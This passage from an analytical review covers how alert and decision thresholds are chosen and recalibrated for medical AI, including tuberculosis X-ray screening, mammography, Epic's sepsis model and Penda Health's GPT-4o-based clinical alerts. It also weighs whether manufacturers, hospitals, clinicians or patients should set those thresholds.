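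A Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, set its threshold gradually, as Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. The team first tried to match its radiologists, who had referred 35% of people for testing. On 641 old X-rays, a threshold of 27 would have given the same referral rate, and the team chose 25 to be safe. The laboratory could handle about 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened. After two weeks the referral rate was 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

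Eight months later, the team reviewed the results of the lowest-scoring referrals. Of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31, only 7 were positive. Raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed those 7 cases, out of 340 found at scores of 28 or more. Staff had at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but they found the change acceptable after seeing these figures. The team ruled out the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, which would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases.

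The team accepted one missed case for every 57 tests avoided, but declined to raise the threshold from 32 to 60, which would have avoided about 15 tests for each additional missed case. These counts leave out people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms, because nobody tested them, so the true share of missed cases was higher at every threshold.

In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) analysed a much larger group of 52,835 people in Uganda whom another product had scored from 0 to 1. The chance of a positive sputum test reached 2%, or one case per 50 tests, at a score of 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women.

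Despite these differences in scores, a single threshold misses only slightly more cases than separate thresholds by age and sex. At the same specificity, the AI detected 75.0% of cases with a single threshold of 0.65 and 76.9% with separate thresholds. The choice affects few people, since 83% scored below 0.1 and only about 3% scored between 0.5 and 0.89. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on largely the same people.

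The level of the programme's single threshold mattered more. Lowering it from the manufacturer's 0.5 to 0.1 raised estimated sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% and cut specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. People who scored below 0.1 were not tested, and these estimates assume that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If 0.3% had it, sensitivity was only 65.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 74.5% at 0.1.

Some patient groups are hard for imaging AI to assess accurately at any threshold. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that tuberculosis can be harder to see on the X-rays of people with HIV, and that lung damage from earlier tuberculosis causes false alarms. In a comparison of several products, researchers set a separate threshold for each country and patient group. At least one product reached or approached the accuracy target in every country, but none did so for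 people with HIV or people who had previously had tuberculosis.

### Mammography: the scores move and the threshold stays

In breast screening, a threshold that worked well can stop working because of a change to the X-ray machine. In an early example from Grampian, Scotland, a commercial AI product was applied to mammograms from 2016 to 2019. At its preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of women for further tests, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. The threshold was at fault, because the product ranked the women well (AUC 0.95).

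While working out a better threshold, the researchers saw the AI's recall rate jump on four machines at different times, coinciding with upgrades to the machines' own software. Monthly recall rates rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it. The AI had not changed, and the human readers did no worse than before. With a separate threshold for each software version (0.27 and 0.43), the AI's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and the AI still flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

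Google's system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it silently at 12 sites of two screening services in 2023 and 2024. They had set each service's threshold using mammograms from around 2016. In the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

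The team wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. After the team reset the thresholds, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at the first service, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which was still far above it. Human readers recalled 4.7% at both. Kelly and colleagues attributed the original error to several changes over the eight years, including newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of patients. In their older data, the AI's recall rate was already 10.9% with a newer model from the same manufacturer, compared with 6.3% with its predecessor.

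The St. Gallen programme used three makes of mammography machine. Blum and colleagues replaced the general threshold of 23 with 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. The share of mammograms that the AI flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the number of cancers it missed fell from 16 to 14 of the 115 found at screening. Most of the gain was a lighter workload, though the AI still flagged twice the share of mammograms that the programme's radiologists currently discuss in conference.

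Separate thresholds also make radiologists' work harder. A score of 20 would be flagged on the Philips machine but not on the other two, so a radiologist who doesn't know this could wrongly dismiss a suspicious Philips image. In programmes that use score bands to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, the same difference would assign mammograms to the wrong number of radiologists. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes might standardise their machines instead, or switch the AI off on a machine where it works badly.

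### When a local threshold corrects a real difference

A new threshold works best when scores have shifted but the ranking of patients has stayed the same. For example, if an upgrade adds 15 points to every mammogram's score, raising the threshold by 15 flags exactly the same women as before. Grampian seems to have been close to this case.

Local thresholds also make sense when the patients or the consequences of a flag differ between settings. Inpatients in Munich had more disease and more complicated X-rays than outpatients. In Manila, the laboratory could run only a limited number of tests, and no manufacturer could have built that limit into a default.

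If the AI's ranking has got worse, changing the threshold cannot repair it. At its best threshold, the AI found 77.1% of the cancers in the Philips group in St. Gallen, while the radiologists had found 94.3%. This comparison favours the radiologists because they found most of the known cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained on too few images from this machine, a problem that only the manufacturer can fix.

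### When it fits noise, and how many cases a site needs

A threshold can also look best by chance. With 20 cancers in the sample, each one changes the measured sensitivity by 5 percentage points. The "best" threshold then tends to fall just below one woman's score, and next year's cancers will have different scores. In St. Gallen, the GE threshold was based on 21 cancers, too few to choose it on one half of the data and test it on the other. The difference between the thresholds for GE (30) and Siemens (37) could easily be chance, since typical scores on the two machines were similar (medians of 8 and 10). The low scores on the Philips machine are real, with a median of 3 across 5,764 mammograms.

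The Munich nodules show how little a few cases can prove. The system found 10 of the 11 nodules in inpatients, a sensitivity of 90.9%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, with n positive cases and a measured sensitivity s, is:

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here that gives 0.909 ± 1.96 × √(0.909 × 0.091 / 11), or 0.909 ± 0.170. The interval runs from 73.9% to 107.9%, which the paper reports as 73.9% to 100%. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the upper limit of 107.9% is a sign that the formula doesn't suit such a small sample. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 62% to 98%.

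The claim that the higher threshold did not reduce sensitivity is just as weak. The AI found ten nodules at the default threshold and still found all ten at the higher one. With so few nodules, the true loss could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The next table uses Wilson's method to show how precise estimates from larger samples would be. The last column is roughly the rate at which British breast screening finds cancer.

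| Positive cases | 95% interval if the system flags 90% of them | People needed if 20% have the disease | If 2% have it | If 0.8% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 250 | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| 138 | 84–94% | 690 | 6,900 | 17,250 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Kelly and colleagues arrive at a similar number for mammography. They estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of women to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. The two London services in their study found 73 cancers in about two months. A hospital that wants separate thresholds by machine, age and breast density will quickly have too few cancers in each group.

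Measuring an alert rate takes far less data than measuring missed cancers. In its first two weeks, one London service ran 2,320 mammograms through the AI, enough to estimate its 12.3% recall rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. A site can therefore learn that its threshold is producing too many alerts long before it can tell how many cancers a higher one would miss. Small samples still give imprecise rates, though. Manila's first adjustment rested on 33 referrals among 88 people, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 48%, on either side of the 35% limit. The team kept counting after the change, and 32.6% of the next 7,994 people were referred at the new threshold, which was within the limit.

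Small sites can borrow positive cases from elsewhere, as the Munich team did with its 563 selected X-rays, but the borrowed cases may differ from the local ones. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such differences by deliberately setting thresholds for three AI systems on mismatched Swedish data. Using thresholds from GE images on Philips images raised the false positive rate by between 63% and 442%. Using thresholds from Philips images on GE images cut the number of cancers detected by between 13% and 33%.

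Subtler mismatches also increased false positives. Taking cancers from recent years and healthy women from earlier years raised them by 87% to 130%. A team could easily make this mistake if it collected its cancer cases separately from its healthy controls. Leaving out the small group of women with the densest breasts raised false positives by 27% to 35%.

In Sweden, Philips images scored higher than GE images with all three AI systems, but in St. Gallen they scored much lower. A programme therefore has to test the AI product and the machine together rather than apply a standard correction for each make of machine. Even two identical machines may process images differently, so Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to count such differences across the United Kingdom in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*.

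### Why an update can invalidate the setting

A threshold is a number on the model's own scale, and a new version may use a different scale. The Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary figures for two versions of CAD4TB, the product used in Manila. "Tests saved" is the share of sputum tests that the programme avoids by not testing everyone.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, version 6 | Sensitivity, version 7 | Tests saved, version 6 | Tests saved, version 7 |
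|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 90% | 30% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 88% | 43% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 85% | 55% | 59% |

Version 7 was more accurate, but a programme that installed it and left the threshold at 50 would have gone from missing 3% of cases to missing 10%. At a threshold of 70, the same update would have reduced the misses. Nobody could have predicted either effect just from knowing that version 7 was more accurate.

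A change in the type of image can have an even larger effect. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* describes a test on localizer images, the overview pictures that a CT scanner takes before the scan itself. At the best threshold from tests of the algorithm's previous version, sensitivity was 16.6% and specificity was 98.8%. A newly chosen threshold raised sensitivity to 61.2% but lowered specificity to 71.7%. Both the image type and the version had changed, so the figures don't show how much each change mattered.

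Hospitals can prepare for an AI update more easily than for an upgrade to the imaging machine. A hospital that keeps its old images and knows what happened to the patients can run the new version of the AI on those images before switching. It can't do this for a machine upgrade, because no images from the upgraded machine exist yet. In Grampian, so few cancers had been found since the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases to set the second threshold.

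Until enough cases accumulate, the alert rate is the main warning sign, but it can mislead because it rises both when the scores drift upwards and when more patients are sick. In London, cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it. A programme that raised its threshold whenever alerts increased would miss more cancers at times when cancer was more common. Comparing the AI's recall rate with the human readers' helps distinguish these causes, since more disease should raise both rates, whereas the Grampian upgrade changed only the AI's. The hospital also needs to record which AI version, machine and machine software each threshold was set for, or it won't know when a threshold is no longer valid.

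## How should alert thresholds be set for systems that interrupt clinicians?

A ward alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is doing something else, whereas a radiologist who sees an AI mark on an X-ray is already reading the image. Alerting software also scores the same patient repeatedly, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If there are too many, staff may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. A hospital therefore has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alert and how often the software may interrupt one nurse or doctor.

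### How many alerts reach one person in a shift

Take software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model sold by Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, gives every patient a new score every 15 minutes, or 48 scores in a 12-hour shift. The number of alerts that one clinician receives is:

alerts per shift = patients covered × share of patients who cross the threshold × alerts per patient who crosses

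The threshold affects how many patients' scores cross it and how long they stay above it. Two other settings control how many alerts each patient triggers. The repeat rule determines whether the software alerts at every score above the threshold or only when the score first crosses it. The snooze period is how long the software waits after an alert before it can alert again about the same patient.

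In an invented example, a doctor covers 40 patients and a nurse covers 5 of them. With the higher threshold, 4 of the 40 patients cross it, and each stays above it for three hours (12 scores per patient). With the lower threshold, 8 patients cross it, and each stays above it for six hours (24 scores per patient).

| Alerts in a 12-hour shift | Doctor, higher threshold | Doctor, lower threshold | Nurse, higher threshold | Nurse, lower threshold |
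|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every score above the threshold | 48 | 192 | 6 | 24 |
| One-hour snooze | 12 | 48 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Eight-hour snooze | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |

Here the snooze period affects the number of alerts more than the threshold does. Adding an eight-hour snooze at the higher threshold cuts the doctor's alerts from 48 to 4, while switching between the two thresholds changes the number by a factor of two to four. Alerting only when a score first rises above the threshold would also produce 4 alerts at the higher threshold and 8 at the lower, unless scores cross the threshold repeatedly.

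Fewer alerts can also mean more patients treated. Suppose a higher threshold detects 60 of every 100 sepsis cases and a lower one detects 80. If staff act on 80% of alerts at the higher threshold, they treat 48 cases early. At the lower threshold, they treat more than 48 only if they act on more than 60% of alerts. If they act on 50%, they treat 40. The treatment-threshold formula assumes a fixed harm per false alarm, but when alerts interrupt clinicians, each extra false alarm can also weaken their response to the next correct alert. A hospital would have to measure how quickly its own staff's response declines as false alarms increase.

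### What the Epic sepsis model showed

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a retrospective test on about 38,000 hospital stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, or about seven false alarms per case found. One suspected weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor, which meant its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

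In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each with its own retrained model. They found the score at which each model reached 60% sensitivity.

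| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of visits flagged (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

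As with mammography machines, a threshold that suits one site may not suit another. The model performed worst at the two hospital systems that consisted only of specialist referral centres, where patients tend to have more complex conditions and more often develop sepsis late in their stay.

The second version was better than the first at all four systems. At 60% sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%, so the second needed roughly half as many flags to find the same number of cases. In the cases the second version caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The study was not designed to show whether the earlier warnings saved lives.

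The results look worse in light of the table's last row. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, and they would be missed at any threshold.

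### Counting patients or counting alerts

The number of false alarms also depends on whether evaluators count by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it, at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counted by patient, the model found 62% of sepsis cases and raised 6 false alerts for each true one. When the team instead checked every hour whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

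Counting false alerts by patient makes the model look better because a patient who stays above the threshold all night counts as one false alert. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), which left less time for false alerts. The count by patient is still more useful for a hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watch list once, but the count by alert is closer to the real workload if a nurse must reassess the patient after every alert.

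Based on the published figures, even with only one alert per patient, the threshold of 25 would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, about 8 of them correctly. Patients over 69 accounted for 24% of the hospital stays but about 60% of the flags, because the model flagged a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. A threshold that looks tolerable on average could therefore overwhelm staff on a ward for older people. Time since admission matters more than time of day. Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived, so emergency staff would get most of them.

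Snoozing reduces the number of alerts but can hide an important one. If a false alert two hours after admission silences the software for eight hours, staff get no warning when the patient deteriorates at hour nine. With an eight-hour snooze, Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. That figure comes from one untuned model, and retrained versions have done much better when researchers counted every prediction. A hospital should still replay its snooze rule on stored scores and check which sepsis patients' alerts it would have silenced. A possible compromise is to let the software override the snooze if the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert.

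### How Penda Health tuned its traffic lights

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult system sends the officers' typed notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which checks them for errors and returns a colour with a short explanation. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer doesn't have to change the decision.

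An earlier version ran only when officers clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that officers used that version in 47% of consultations over three months in 2024. Penda then made the checks automatic, so it had to decide when the software should alert officers and how serious a problem had to be to warrant an alert. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the team made these decisions.

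The team first had to decide when the model should run. They considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and leaves the field. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes, causing a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups until engineers changed the trigger.

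Usability depended heavily on the severity thresholds. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so the team made that threshold more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. The team used officers' feedback from surveys and online discussions to stop requests for tests that the clinics didn't have. Staff who watched officers at work also found that responses arrived too late, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

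The first design had only red pop-ups, so it couldn't flag moderate problems without interrupting officers. The team added yellow for these problems, and then added green because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. A yellow warning can still be important. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow box prompted her to check his heart. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

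AI Consult produced 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit, so an officer who saw 20 patients in a shift would get about 150. In 35% to 45% of visits, the first response in at least one category was red, so the officer would get pop-ups for 7 to 9 of those patients. That is a lot of interruptions, but far fewer than if all 150 responses caused one.

### Did the alerts help?

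Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult, and the software ran silently for the others. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

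The alerts did little at first. In the opening month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached officers, appointed colleagues as champions and showed each officer how they ranked on unresolved reds. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The software also became faster and more reliable around this time, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from coaching and how much from better alerts. Ranking officers on unresolved reds also rewards them for clearing red alerts even when the alerts are wrong.

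In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a harmful event. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

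The trial therefore did not show that patients got better more often. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. But reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI Consult group. Unlike in the first study, officers got no extra incentives to use the alerts. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of 1,000 reviewed red alerts, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

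### A threshold written in words

Epic's software compares a number with a threshold. GPT-4o gives Penda no such number, so the threshold consists of instructions in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. It has three parts:

- Severity definitions. For clinical notes, red means a serious omission or contradiction that prevents proper diagnosis or treatment. The prompt calls this a "dialed-up threshold" and tells the model not to use red for minor gaps, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.
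- Examples. The prompt shows the model sample cases with the correct colour. In one, a feverish four-year-old has a severe headache and nobody has recorded a check for meningitis, which is red.
- Trigger rules. Ordinary software decides when to call the model and which parts of the record to send.

A threshold written in words can contradict itself, unlike a single number. In the published prompt for vital signs, a patient with breathing problems and no recorded respiratory rate is yellow under the severity definitions. Further down, the same omission "triggers Red", and one of the examples is also red. Nobody can tell from the prompt which rating the model will give in each case.

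The model's built-in normal ranges can also be wrong for a particular clinic. In the safety review of the earlier version, Agweyu and colleagues found that the model had flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinic can correct this by writing the local limit into the prompt, but only after someone notices the error.

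A threshold written into a prompt is harder to test than a numerical one. A hospital can try different numerical thresholds on stored scores, and raising the number can only remove flags. With a prompt, it has to rerun the model on every record for each new wording, and a stricter definition of red might remove some alerts but unexpectedly add others. The answers can also vary between runs on the same record. The trial team limited this variation with a fixed, version-controlled prompt and a setting that makes the model's output less random. Replacing GPT-4o with another model would still change the threshold, even if the prompt stayed the same.

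The right answer is also harder to establish. A sputum test can settle whether someone has tuberculosis, but deciding whether a gap in the notes deserves a red alert takes judgement. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Korom and colleagues checked the colours against these ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, by the last colour AI Consult gave.

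| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked visits sensibly by errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but had no detectable relationship to errors in the tests that officers ordered. Moving the alert threshold for tests would therefore only have changed the number of alerts. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green.

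In the trial, the expert panel rated the advice in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. This is better evidence for the quality of the advice than for the choice of threshold. Good advice may not justify a pop-up, and a sample of red alerts excludes any serious problems that the model marked yellow or green.

A clinic can make a threshold written in words easier to test. It can move anything countable out of the prompt and into ordinary code, which can detect an empty blood pressure field and will give the same answer every time. For the rest, several clinicians can agree on the right colour for a few hundred past visits, including many that deserve red. After every change to the prompt or model, the clinic can run those visits several times and count how many moved up or down in severity. It can then run the new version for a week or two without showing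 alerts, to see how many pop-ups each officer would get.

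## Who should set the threshold: the manufacturer, the hospital, the clinician or the patient?

At Penda, a small team decided which problems should trigger a red alert, and clinical officers influenced that choice through their feedback. Another organisation might have bought a product with a fixed alert threshold, or let each officer choose one. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. People disagree about that number, and manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients each have a claim to decide it.

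### The manufacturer: one tested setting

A manufacturer usually has far more cases with known outcomes than any single buyer. It can choose a threshold on one set of patients, test it on another and publish the resulting sensitivity and specificity. If every hospital uses the same threshold, a fault found at one site can alert the others, and nobody can make the system perform worse by changing the setting. Small hospitals benefit most from a manufacturer's threshold, because they would need years to collect enough positive cases to test their own.

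A well-tested setting can still be a poor one for the job. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* examined a dental imaging product whose manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 0.50. For root canals that a dentist had missed during earlier treatment, sensitivity was 69.6% and specificity 99.6%. At a threshold of 0.09, sensitivity would have been 97.5% and specificity 88.5%. If 5% of cases had such a canal, the lower threshold would raise about 7.5 extra false alarms for each extra canal found. A dentist who can dismiss a false alarm with a second look at the scan might gladly accept that. (The 0.09 is no better as a universal setting, since it comes from Youden's index and one centre's data.)

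Manufacturers can meet much of this objection by testing several thresholds and offering them as performance levels. Users then choose among settings with known results, but those results come from the manufacturer's test patients. The same threshold can perform very differently on another make of machine, as it did with the St. Gallen mammograms, so someone local still has to check the chosen setting.

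### The hospital: its patients and its capacity

The hospital knows its own patients, and Rudolph and colleagues' Munich study showed how much the mix of patients can matter, even within one building. The hospital also sees harms to patients other than the one flagged. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists for specialists are long, false positives delay treatment for people who need it. A doctor deciding about one patient has little reason to consider that delay.

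But a hospital also has its own interests. One of the Kenyan radiologists interviewed by Zając and colleagues expected the management of a private hospital to insist on a setting that would "catch it all", because private hospitals there face more lawsuits than public ones. The radiologist added that this would irritate some radiologists. A low threshold protects the hospital in court, but radiologists and patients have to deal with the false alarms. A hospital short of money is instead tempted to raise the threshold until it can afford the follow-up.

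Committees may also base a threshold on a statistic that has no clinical meaning. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* compared published cut-offs for three measurements used in heart disease. The "optimal" values differed almost entirely because the average patient differed from study to study. According to the review, guideline writers may have to explain to readers how a committee can know what is best for a patient it has never met.

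The best argument for hospital control is that other people can inspect it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats AI as an opportunity to make the values behind decisions explicit, instead of leaving them unspoken or to medical professionals alone. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) similarly recommends that insurers who use AI output to decide what they will pay for should justify the threshold by the consequences of the available actions and fix it in advance, so that auditors can check each determination. If a hospital writes down that it accepts 20 false alarms to find one more case, staff and patients can dispute that choice. The hospital would find it much harder to state in writing that it chose a threshold to reduce lawsuits.

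### The clinician: the case and the workload

Zając and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what clinicians want. They held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, using mock-ups and successive prototypes of a chest X-ray tool. The radiologists wanted different thresholds for different findings, but they also had reasons that went beyond the finding itself:

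- Radiologists differ in skill. A senior Kenyan radiologist with administrative experience did not want to set one threshold for the whole department: "I'd rather let people set it for themselves."
- Trainees learn from the tool. Both juniors and their supervisors leaned towards showing trainees only high-confidence findings, since doubtful ones might confuse them. This would also hide more true findings from the readers most likely to overlook them.
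- The workload changes during the week. A radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital thought a lower threshold on Fridays could stop critical X-rays from waiting over the weekend. The drawback is more flags on a day when the list is already long, and if too many X-rays get priority, the priority means little.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) raises another possible reason for individual settings. A person who already finds most true cases might work best with an algorithm whose flags are nearly always right, or with one that is good at recognising negative cases. If people differ in which of these helps them most, the best threshold will also differ between them.

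However, the radiologists could not predict what their adjustments would do, whether it was a senior doctor in Kenya or a junior one in Denmark. Being able to move a threshold doesn't give someone real control if they don't know what effect the change will have.

A study of 13 people can reveal reasons for wanting control, but not how common those reasons are. The team recruited partly through its professional networks, and only six participants used the final prototype, according to its list of sessions. The clearest support for individual thresholds came from one person. The radiologists worked on anonymised X-rays without the patients' other records, and the study did not measure whether they read more accurately with their own settings. The participants' difficulty in foreseeing the effects of a setting is the more dependable finding, because it persisted even when the prototype showed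 an estimate of false positives.

Individual settings also make care depend on who is on shift. According to *The threshold model revisited*, physicians probably already act on different thresholds, and this may partly explain the large variation in medical practice. Building these differences into software would preserve them and create more settings to monitor. If 13 radiologists each had separate thresholds for 10 findings, there would be 130 thresholds, each with too few cases to test it.

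A hospital could reduce both problems by letting clinicians move a threshold only within a tested range, and by showing them the expected number of flags and misses before they confirm the change. It could also keep the alerts unchanged and let radiologists view lower-scoring marks when a case looks difficult. This gives the radiologist more information about that patient without changing which patients get priority.

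### The patient: whose risk it is

If a system misses a tumour or prompts an unneeded biopsy, the patient bears most of the harm. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an argument by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and co-authors in radiology, philosophy and AI. It runs as follows:

1. Every threshold reflects a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.
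2. Patients differ in that judgement. Some would accept surgery for a benign tumour to avoid any chance of missing a cancer, and others want above all to stay out of hospital.
3. A built-in threshold therefore imposes one attitude on everybody, and it hides the uncertainty from the people it affects.
4. Clinicians should instead see the probability and weigh it with the patient's values.

Creel and her co-authors also accept software that tailors its recommendation to the patient's values, provided a clinician can overturn the recommendation. They propose learning those values through a short questionnaire before the examination, with a sensible default for patients who have no clear preference or do not want to answer.

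Software that used the 6% threshold derived by Wynants and colleagues and showed only a label would classify a woman with a 4% risk of ovarian cancer as low-risk. She might be one of the cautious people who would choose surgery at 1%, but neither she nor her doctor would know there was anything to discuss. Wynants and colleagues also describe couples with fertility problems, for whom a personal estimate of the chance of pregnancy is useful even when the model is only moderately good at distinguishing couples who will conceive from those who won't. The researchers believe that patients' views of benefits and harms tend to differ from physicians' and ultimately matter more.

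*Accuracy Is Not Risk* gives an illustration in which a patient with chest pain probably has a harmless condition but has a 5.57% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. An insurer with a 2% risk threshold for covering a scan would pay if it knew the risk, but might refuse if it knew only the most likely diagnosis.

The closest published exchange concerns treatment recommendations rather than diagnostic thresholds. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall argued that medical AI needs "value-flexibility", the ability to follow the values of different patients. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci criticised the argument and described it as "technoapocalyptic". McDougall (2019) rejected that description in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, maintaining that the technology brings both risks and opportunities. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) returned to the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and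 value flexibility*. The exchange leaves open whether patient-specific thresholds would work in a clinic, where they face at least four difficulties.

**Some scores are not reliable probabilities.** A patient can't weigh a risk that the software reports wrongly. The dental product gave probabilities that were systematically too low for apical lesions (damage around the tip of a tooth's root). The error in the study was 1.78 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds). If it were the same at every score, a reported 10% would mean a real risk of about 40%. A patient with that score who had chosen a threshold of 20% would then decline treatment they would have wanted. Recalibration on local cases can correct this. Until someone does it, showing the raw number may mislead patients more than a tested label would.

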